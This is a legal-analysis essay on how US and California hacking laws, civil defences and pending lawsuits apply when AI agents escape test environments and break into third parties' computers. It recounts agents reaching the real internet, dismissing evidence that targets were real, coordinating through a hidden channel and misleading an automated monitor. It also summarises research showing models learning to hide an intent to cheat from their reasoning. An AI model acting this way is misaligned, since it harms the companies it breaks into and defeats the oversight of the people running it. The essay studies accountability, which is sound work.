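California's CDAFA punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. "Knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally" if intention means a conscious objective. An engineer who was practically certain that an agent would break into other companies' systems would knowingly cause the access, even if she wanted the agent to stay in the test. She would not knowingly cause it if she thought there was only a modest chance of a break-in.

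The word order in California's statute is less helpful to a mistaken defendant. "Knowingly" and "without permission" appear side by side, so a prosecutor could argue that a person need only know that she is accessing a computer and in fact lack permission. But California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that bring an act within the law, and lack of permission is one of those facts. The Code also excuses people whose mistake of fact disproves criminal intent. Together, these provisions should protect a defendant who is prosecuted after an honest mistake of fact. It is less certain how they apply when a company sues, although the civil claim depends on the same offence.

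Unknowingly causing access should not be enough either. A company that left a test machine connected to the internet may have helped cause a break-in, but if nobody there knew about the connection, it is hard to say that anyone did so knowingly.

An owner who sues under the CDAFA need not show a $5,000 loss. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under the statute in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The nonprofit wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing third parties' systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The suit may face an obstacle because the CDAFA gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer, program or data.

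### Two employees

Suppose an engineer tests an agent by having it break into practice machines, which she has permission to attack. She tells it that it has no internet access, and believes this herself, but it finds an open connection and breaks into a real company's systems. A prosecutor would struggle to show either that she intended the outside access or that she knew that access was unauthorized, because she expected the agent to stay on the practice machines. The prosecutor could argue that she intended a break-in and was wrong only about whose computer it would be, but unlike the tester who mistyped an address, she never chose the company's machine.

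Her carelessness would not change this, because she did not intend what followed, even if she could have found the connection with a two-minute check. The offence of causing damage and loss seems to pose the greatest risk to her because it requires no fault about the damage, but it still requires the same intentional access. The agent's notes would matter little unless she had read them or a court treated the agent's state of mind as hers. She could still face a negligence claim.

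The legal position of an employee who had seen warnings depends on what was in them. The case against him would be weakest if he had only read about break-ins at other companies. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that after several incidents an AI company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. This is a good argument that the company knew of a risk, but a less convincing one that someone knew a particular test would lead to a break-in, let alone wanted it to.

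Suppose instead that the employee knew this agent had got onto the internet during an earlier run, and he restarted the test without fixing the gap. He would probably be reckless in the ordinary sense. Alston & Bird suggests that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could affect whether prosecutors can prove the required intent or knowledge. Such evidence could make a jury doubt his claim that he expected the agent to stay inside. But if the jury believed he hoped the problem would not recur, it would not find that he had the conscious objective the Senate committee described.

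Wilful blindness would only partly help the prosecution. If he had muted the security alerts because he strongly suspected that the agent was in someone else's system, a court could treat him as knowing that it had no permission to be there. Whether he intended the access would still be an open question, because courts developed the doctrine as a substitute for knowledge.

The case against him becomes much stronger if he watches the agent enter a stranger's server, realizes that the access is unauthorized, and lets it continue because he wants the test result. He might argue that failing to stop the agent is not "accessing" a computer. A prosecutor would reply that he started the agent and was still running it.

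Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments, the containment they relied on and who approved each reduction in safeguards. They think such a record can be an effective defence to a recklessness claim. The record could also help the other side, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a memo describing how an agent might escape is good evidence that its readers knew of that risk. A company would be in a much better position if it had acted on the memo.

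### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap between recklessness and intent with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had announced the legislation, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

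Under a bill proposed by a US senator, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. The penalties would be criminal and civil, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

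If the law counted the employee who restarted the test as an operator, this would mean that a prosecutor no longer had to prove he intended the agent to enter anyone's computer. But that description does not make clear whether the operator or the agent must be reckless. If it is the agent, courts would have to decide what it means for software to disregard a risk consciously, and they might study remarks like Mythos 5's "lazy hedge". A requirement that the operator be reckless would be easier to apply.

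The standard for developers is lower still, because a company can have "reason to know" something without knowing it. That is close to negligence, which is an unusual basis for a serious federal crime. *Elonis* would not prevent Congress from choosing that standard, since the presumption about intent applies where a statute is unclear. The bill would also have to be reconciled with the existing bar on suits for negligently designed software. Hawley has described the aim as liability for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but a statute limited to recklessness would require proof that the developer was aware of the risk.

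Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". This objection has some force, since a rule written only for AI agents could treat a company more harshly than one whose ordinary software did the same damage. Supporters of an amendment can answer that ordinary software rarely picks its own targets, so its operator usually has to choose to break in.

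At a Senate hearing on 30 September, several of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried about falling behind China if Congress restrained AI companies. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He told the senators that having to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws in some cases. Under strict liability, an injured company would not have to prove what anyone at the developer had believed about the test.

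## Whose belief counts when the agent is not a legal person?

Strict liability would make beliefs irrelevant, but under existing hacking statutes a prosecutor still has to prove what somebody knew or intended. In the 2026 tests, Anthropic's staff thought the exercise was sealed off from the internet, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at action 1,820 that it had found a real website. A court could look for the guilty state of mind in individual engineers, the company as a whole, someone who deceived the agent, or the agent itself, and that choice may decide the case.

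### The people who use the software

Under the conventional American view, only people's beliefs count. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law on people who act for others, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which cannot be legal agents (§ 1.04, comment e). Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that a legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. Animals cannot be legal agents either, and the Restatement's notes cite a robbery case in which the court treated a dog as a dangerous weapon.

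Powell thinks the Restatement was written with simpler programs in mind. The comment covers programs as they are "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons under agency law. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reply that AI agents are still software. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than apply its rules to programs directly.

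The classification affects mistakes about permission because agency law gives weight to what a human agent reasonably believes. If Anthropic had hired a human to take its test, a court deciding whether he had stayed within his authority would ask how he reasonably understood the prompt. If Claude is an instrument, the court would instead examine the people who set up the test.

Those people would probably have the same defence as the engineer who honestly believes that her test is sealed, and Opus 4.7's remark about a real website would not count against them because nobody read it at the time. But this approach rewards inattention, because a company whose staff never look at an agent's notes will know less than one whose staff read them, and will be safer under any statute that requires knowledge.

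### The programmer's knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software designed by B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen. When the software could not get price data from the exchange, it offered to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine left the exchange with very few orders. The exchange's system then closed two other traders' positions and bought ether on their behalf. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

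Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known it. If two people had made the deal face to face, the court could have asked what the seller was thinking when they agreed, but two programs had made it and no human at B2C2 was aware of it. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had written the software when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine lost on this point, and the majority also doubted that the buyers' mistake was of a kind that could undo a contract.

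The majority considered Boonen's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, so that nobody could discover a mistake after starting a program and leave it running to profit from it. By the same reasoning, an Anthropic engineer who had read Opus 4.7's note at action 1,820 and let the run continue would have had the relevant knowledge. The programmer did not have to foresee the exact mistake, only that type of mistake. A claimant could use this against OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, though the CFAA would still require intent.

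This method is harder to use with an AI agent because the judges relied on B2C2's software being deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so they could trace a trade back to the person who had written the rule behind it. Claude can act differently from the same starting point. For example, Anthropic's internal research model stopped on its own in the original run but rarely did so in replays. No engineer had decided whether it would stop. There was also no single programmer, since Anthropic and Irregular had split the work.

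The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He left open whose mental state matters when a business makes contracts through such a system and no human is involved at the time. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that question.

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, proposed a test that does not depend on how the software works. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the programs were doing. Boonen had in fact emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". An engineer who saw Opus 4.7 downloading real users' email addresses would probably have reacted similarly. But Lord Mance wanted to reverse a windfall, which is much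 milder than a conviction. A prosecutor who must prove that an engineer knew something has to show more than that she would have known it if she had looked.

### The company's knowledge

A company has no mind of its own either, so courts treat some of its employees' acts and knowledge as the company's, which lawyers call attribution. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains, the Supreme Court approved attribution for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The government had prosecuted the railway and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured customers. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

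Attribution is straightforward when one employee has the whole guilty state of mind. In a large organisation, however, several people may each know only part of what happened. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank was legally required to report withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff when they divide up the work.

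Critics of this "collective knowledge" doctrine object that it can treat a company as knowing something that nobody there ever knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to use it to prove knowledge under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. A year earlier, in a case against tobacco companies, the same court had said that corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees" (quoted in an article on Mondaq).

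Even where courts accept the doctrine, it works better for knowledge than for intent. And while one employee's knowledge of a server fault can be combined with another's knowledge of a security alert, two employees' innocent intentions cannot be combined into a guilty one. In the bank's case, prosecutors still had to prove that the bank had broken the reporting law wilfully, and they did so partly with evidence that it was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

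Collective knowledge would be a greater legal risk for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because several OpenAI employees each knew part of what was happening before the break-in. A court that combined their knowledge could find that OpenAI knew another escape was likely, but it would still need evidence that the company intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

There is no knowledge to combine at Anthropic, because neither it nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Even if an engineer at Irregular had known, that knowledge would not be added to Anthropic's, because the doctrine combines only what employees of the same company know. The Mondaq article gives a hypothetical example of the same gap. A struggling hospital tells its billing agent to maximize income without breaking the law, and after some months the agent starts to overcharge the government. If no employee notices, a court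 has no guilty knowledge to attribute to the hospital.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would close this gap by treating a company's algorithms as part of its mind. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he draws on a philosophical theory that a mind can include things outside the head. In the best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. He has written a museum's address in it, and on their view he already believes the museum is there before he looks it up. Diamantis argues that algorithms can play a similar part in a company's thinking, so the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

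Under this proposal, Anthropic would have known from action 1,820 that it was attacking a real company's website, even though no employee knew. But the proposal could also give the company a defence. If Claude Mythos 5's conclusions count as Anthropic's, then Anthropic honestly believed that its malicious package was going to a simulated registry. That defence could undermine Diamantis's aim, which is to stop companies from escaping liability by handing decisions to software.

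The proposal also needs a limit on what counts as the company's memory. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned more transcripts than its staff could read. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he uses it all the time. Notes that a model relies on during a run play a similar role, but an unopened archive does not.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis later compared algorithms to workers and proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability. Just Security considers how the 1909 railway rule might apply if courts accepted such a comparison. The courts would ask whether the AI had acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. Anthropic would find it hard to deny either point, because Claude was trying to retrieve a flag for Anthropic's own test.

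### Deceiving an innocent agent

Criminal law already has a rule for people who commit crimes by tricking somebody else. Suppose a burglar calls a locksmith to a stranger's house, says he lives there and has lost his keys, and asks him to drill out the lock. The locksmith is innocent because he believes the story, but the burglar is as guilty as if he had drilled the lock himself. Lawyers call the locksmith an innocent agent.

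*The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates the doctrine with an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of the child's murder, but his wife, who did not know about the poison, was not. The doctrine also covers false assurances about permission. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak had led his friend Cogan to believe that Leak's wife consented to sex with Cogan, though Leak knew she did not. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's rape conviction because he had believed she consented, but upheld Leak's. In the United States, the federal statute 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if he did it himself.

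*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises a model by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy called "perpetrator-via-another". The model treats an AI program like a young child, or a dog whose owner orders it to attack, and treats the programmer or user who gave the instruction as the offender. A court can apply this model without deciding whether software has beliefs.

The espionage campaign reported in November 2025 fits that description. Claude's apparent belief that it was doing defensive testing would help a prosecutor explain how the operators carried out the break-ins, but the operators themselves had the guilty state of mind.

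A locksmith who realises that his caller is a burglar but drills the lock anyway becomes an offender himself, with the burglar as his accomplice. An AI agent may likewise detect that its user's story is false and still carry on. It would be strange if this helped the user, who wanted the break-in all along. Because the agent cannot be guilty of anything, the simplest solution is to keep treating it as the user's instrument.

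The user may have a better argument against liability if the agent does more than he wanted. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user would not be liable for an unrelated crime that he neither intended nor foresaw. For example, someone who poses as a security tester to get an agent to copy a rival's customer list may not have intended it to wipe the rival's backups as well.

Anthropic's tests do not fit the innocent-agent doctrine because nobody deliberately deceived Claude. The prompt was false, but the people responsible for it believed it. Under another of Hallevy's models, programmers and users are responsible for crimes that are a natural and probable consequence of their actions. Kingston points out, though, that American courts use that idea for accomplices who knew a criminal scheme was under way, and a capture-the-flag exercise on a practice target is lawful.

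### The agent's own state

Some scholars would apply legal duties to the agent directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. It argues that developers should design agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. The agents would have legal duties but would not need the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment of the idea, cites an existing parallel in Spanish law.

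If an agent had a duty not to enter computers without authorization, a court could ask whether the agent knew it lacked authorization. The answer would differ between the Claude models, even though Anthropic's staff were equally unaware in every case. Opus 4.7 is the hardest to excuse, because it recognised that the company was real and admitted when questioned that it had no permission. The internal research model is easier to excuse, because it investigated its surroundings and stopped after realising that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

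Mythos 5's position is less clear. Anthropic reports that when the model uploaded its package, it did not know of the security company it broke into. But it had considered whether publishing the package would be a real attack and had argued itself out of the idea, which might be reckless in a human.

A court cannot imprison an agent or collect damages from it, so a finding about what the agent believed would matter only if somebody else bore the consequences. If the developer bore them, and the agent's honest mistake were a defence, the developer could escape liability by training the model to believe whatever its prompt said and then writing in every prompt that nothing was real. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it has criticised its own models for explaining away evidence. But such a defence would give other developers less reason to make their models more sceptical. A developer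 has a great deal of influence over how easily its model is fooled, unlike an employer who hires a security guard who is already gullible.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors whom the Mondaq article cites, would judge AI agents and the companies that use them by objective standards such as negligence. That would remove the need to decide what an agent believed.

Another objection is that an agent may behave lawfully only when it is being assessed, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". A model could learn to write notes that sound law-abiding without becoming any less likely to break into a computer. Developers might encourage this by accident. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. When the researchers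 penalised it for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. If a company's liability depended on its model's notes, the company would have a strong incentive to penalise incriminating notes in a similar way.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's notes can be useful evidence even if a court considers only what people believed, much as a car's data recorder can show when the driver braked without having a state of mind itself. American courts generally do not treat a machine's output as hearsay, since hearsay is a statement by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay. A judge might be more cautious about sentences that explain a decision than about map coordinates, and the other side could still argue that the notes were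 unreliable.

An agent's notes can help show what a prompt led it to infer. Anthropic's prompt said Mythos 5 had no internet access, and the model interpreted genuine security certificates as part of a simulation. A hacked company could use the notes to argue that the false statement contributed to the break-in, while Anthropic could use them to argue that the model had also noticed strong signs that the prompt was wrong. Rerunning the model with a corrected prompt would give better evidence of how much the statement mattered.

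Mythos 5 wrote in its notes that it would be wrong to publish its package on the real registry, and it wrote this long before it succeeded in doing so. Someone reading along would have had plenty of time to intervene. Opus 4.7 gave less notice, because it had already found the company when it wrote that the website was real. But it had not yet read the users' data or deleted an account, so someone reading live could have prevented some of the harm.

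Whether a company could realistically have caught such a remark is a separate question. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary supervision will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. But Opus 4.7's remark was in plain English, and a simple search for phrases like "real website" might have found it. Still, companies should not rely on the notes alone, since Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated misled Anthropic's automated monitor.

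Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. One kind of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, along with the answer found there. Claude mentioned that kind of hint 41% of the time, and R1 19%.

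A court should be careful about drawing conclusions from what an agent's notes leave out. In Anthropic's replays, for example, Opus 4.7 almost never mentioned permission unprompted, yet a banner forbidding access sharply reduced its activity.

A model's notes are more reliable evidence when the model needs them to do the work. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model uses to solve a problem from reasoning that merely rationalises an answer. When a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the model struggled to hide what it was doing. Mythos 5 needed hours of planning to get a package onto PyPI, so its notes are probably good evidence of what it was trying to do and when. Its statements that the internet was simulated are weaker evidence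 of why it went ahead, because it could have followed the same plan without them.

Lawyers can't rerun a human defendant's decision with one fact changed, but doing this with a model can give better evidence about causes. The developer usually controls the model and the records, so a hacked company would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to run its own tests, and would have to act before the evidence disappeared. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI as a precedent for ordering the preservation of chat logs. To allow replays, a court would also have to order the developer to keep the version of the model that carried out the break-in, its prompt, and the software that ran the test.

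## Can a company defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own?

In a California civil case, a company can no longer argue that it is not responsible because its AI acted autonomously. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI did, or that somebody else was at fault. When an agent acted on a false belief, the barred argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones. Courts may have to separate them in two California lawsuits that OpenAI now faces over the Hugging Face break-in.

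### The California rule

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused them harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI broadly enough to include any AI agent.

Those three verbs probably cover developers, deployers, users and any evaluator that runs a model. A firm that only builds a practice network, as Irregular did for Anthropic, could argue that it did none of these things.

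The rule applies only to civil defendants, as Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office (2025) explained in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, so a prosecutor could not use it. It also would not help a company suing under the CFAA, because a state cannot change the defences to a federal claim. Krell, who wrote the bill, was worried about cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the bill's wording does not limit it to chatbots.

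The section removes a defence without giving anyone a new right to sue. A plaintiff still needs an existing claim, such as negligence, and must prove every part of it. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

Employers have long been in a similar position. If the locksmith who drilled the wrong door works for a firm, the firm cannot defeat the stranger's claim by pointing out that he chose the door himself. But employers are automatically liable for most wrongs their staff commit on the job, while Section 1714.46 does not make a company automatically liable for its AI agent.

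Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Under the final text, now in the California Civil Code, a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It may also present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which a court can use to divide responsibility. Software is probably neither, so a company could not ask a jury to assign, say, 60% of the blame to its model.

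### Is a misled agent a defence?

An agent's belief that it was in a simulation helps explain why it broke into a computer, but does not by itself explain why the company should not be responsible. Whether section 1714.46 allows the company to rely on that belief therefore depends on what the company uses it to argue.

Suppose one of the companies that Claude broke into sued Anthropic in California. Anthropic could not defend itself by arguing that Claude had reached its own conclusion about the network and so the break-in was Claude's doing. But it could argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, because no careful evaluator would have expected a model to dismiss genuine security certificates as part of a simulation. Both arguments would rely on the same transcript.

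The section forbids only part of some arguments. In negligence law, for example, a later event can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility if it was independent and unexpected enough. Lawyers call this a superseding cause. A company that described its agent's behaviour this way would be arguing both that the agent acted independently, which the section forbids, and that nobody could have expected the behaviour, which the section allows.

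The most sensible reading of the section is probably that a company may show what it could and could not have foreseen, but may never use its agent's independence as an excuse in itself. If companies could always recast the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability, the prohibition would achieve very little. But if judges excluded all evidence that an agent had behaved unexpectedly, they would ignore the part of the section that preserves foreseeability.

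The company's defense also depends on who caused the false belief. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, so evidence that the prompt misled Claude would implicate Anthropic. Anthropic could still ask the court to consider Irregular's share of the fault for the open connection. In the espionage campaign reported in 2025, the operators lied to Claude, and Anthropic could blame them without arguing that Claude acted on its own.

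Claude Mythos 5 was mistaken partly because it explained away signs that the internet was real. Nobody else is to blame for that reasoning, so Anthropic would have to argue that it could not have foreseen it. That argument will be weaker if a model reasons this way again, because Anthropic has now published a detailed account of it.

If a claim requires knowledge, a company can also deny that anyone there knew what the agent was doing. Section 1714.46 does not list this among the arguments it preserves, but the company can still make it, because it would be disputing something the plaintiff has to prove rather than asserting that the AI caused the harm. The section is therefore most useful to plaintiffs whose claims do not require knowledge.

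### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. No court has yet made findings on LASST's allegations.

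LASST argues that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, California's hacking statute, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing others to access them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code. LASST cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than OpenAI, did the hacking. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible as "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm".

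The section may help LASST show that OpenAI caused the access, but not that it did so "knowingly". To show knowledge, LASST relies largely on the earlier escapes and the takeover of an internal server, after which OpenAI resumed testing. If LASST proves that OpenAI understood what had happened, it will have good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape. It would still have to persuade the court that OpenAI knew the agents would enter another company's computers, or that knowing about the risk was enough.

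LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Citing METR's review, it says the reasoning of some agents showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". These remarks would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that its agents all honestly believed they had permission. But the remarks are evidence of OpenAI's own knowledge only if an employee read them in time or a court treats the agents' knowledge as the company's.

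The CDAFA lets only an owner or lessee sue, and LASST did not own any of the computers, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by proving that it violated another statute. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a group use the Unfair Competition Law to sue a supermarket chain over cigarette sales to minors, even though the criminal statute on such sales gave the group no right to sue.

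Voters narrowed this route in 2004 by requiring private plaintiffs to show that they had lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says its employees spent dozens of hours explaining the break-in to officials, advocacy groups and the public instead of working on other projects. A 2023 precedent, *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, helps LASST. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's referral policy, and the California Supreme Court accepted that this could count as a loss.

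However, the court held that an organisation must have spent the time responding to a threat to its existing mission, and that time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. It could also argue that section 1714.46 does not apply, because the section concerns AI that harmed "the plaintiff" and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would presumably answer that its staff would not have lost those hours if the agents had not attacked.

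LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. Hugging Face could sue under the CDAFA directly rather than through another law, and could show a loss much more easily.

LASST wants court orders and its legal fees rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not offer. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's systems without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. The word "knowingly" would limit that order considerably. If OpenAI's staff believed that their next test was sealed and an agent got out anyway, OpenAI would probably not have violated the order. An order to monitor every test live would avoid this problem, but a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring.

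OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response. He called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### The state's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI organisations in the same court, accusing them of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the BBC reported that this appeared to be the first such suit by a US state over the incident. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, and asked a court in September to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

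The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that the AI systems simply went rogue. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for its tests, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. These allegations are meant to show that the attack was foreseeable, which OpenAI could still dispute under section 1714.46. No court has yet decided whether these allegations, or those in LASST's suit, are true.

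The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect another escape. But the figure alone does not show how many of these agents entered anyone else's computers, or how many incidents came before the Hugging Face attack. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents and has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

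The state also alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to users and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, because a statement can violate the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to mislead the public. Whether an agent acted on its own is irrelevant to this claim, because the claim concerns what OpenAI told people.

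The public nuisance claim is more unusual. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California courts have also applied the idea to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. To be liable, the companies had to have known about the danger when they promoted the paint, but not which children it would poison.

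California argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is at risk from OpenAI's tests and should not have to pay for protection against them. OpenAI could reply that a hacked company suffered a private wrong and can sue for itself. The Hugging Face attack was also over within days, whereas lead paint was still on the walls of people's homes when the court ruled. California responds that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger and points to other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on a foreign government's health database.

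The state wants civil penalties and orders requiring OpenAI to end the danger and change its practices. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every user who received a misleading assurance. Judges also consider whether the misconduct was wilful when setting the amount, so what OpenAI knew could affect the penalty even if the state need not prove knowledge to win.

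According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have recognised. Other companies' agents did break out of tests in 2026, as Anthropic's disclosures show. But the argument is risky in court, because OpenAI could presumably foresee a problem that every major lab had identified. The argument would help OpenAI more if the other labs had recognised the problem only after July. Anthropic, for instance, found its own break-ins because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

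### Which claims would reach an agent that thought it was in a simulation?

The claims differ in what the company must have known, and only some would work against a company whose staff and agent were both mistaken.

| Claim | What the company must have known | If the agent believed it was in a simulation and staff believed the test was sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice, based on the CDAFA (LASST) | That it was accessing a computer, or causing access to one, probably including the lack of permission | Probably fails |
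| Unfair practice | Nothing in particular; the court judges the practice itself | Could succeed |
| Misleading statements about safety | Nothing in particular; the statements must be likely to mislead | Could succeed if the company had made such statements |
| Public nuisance | Probably that its testing was dangerous | Could succeed if the company knew of the danger |

Suppose California brought these claims against Anthropic over the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. A CDAFA claim would probably fail because nobody seems to have known about the open connection, and what Mythos 5 believed would make little difference.

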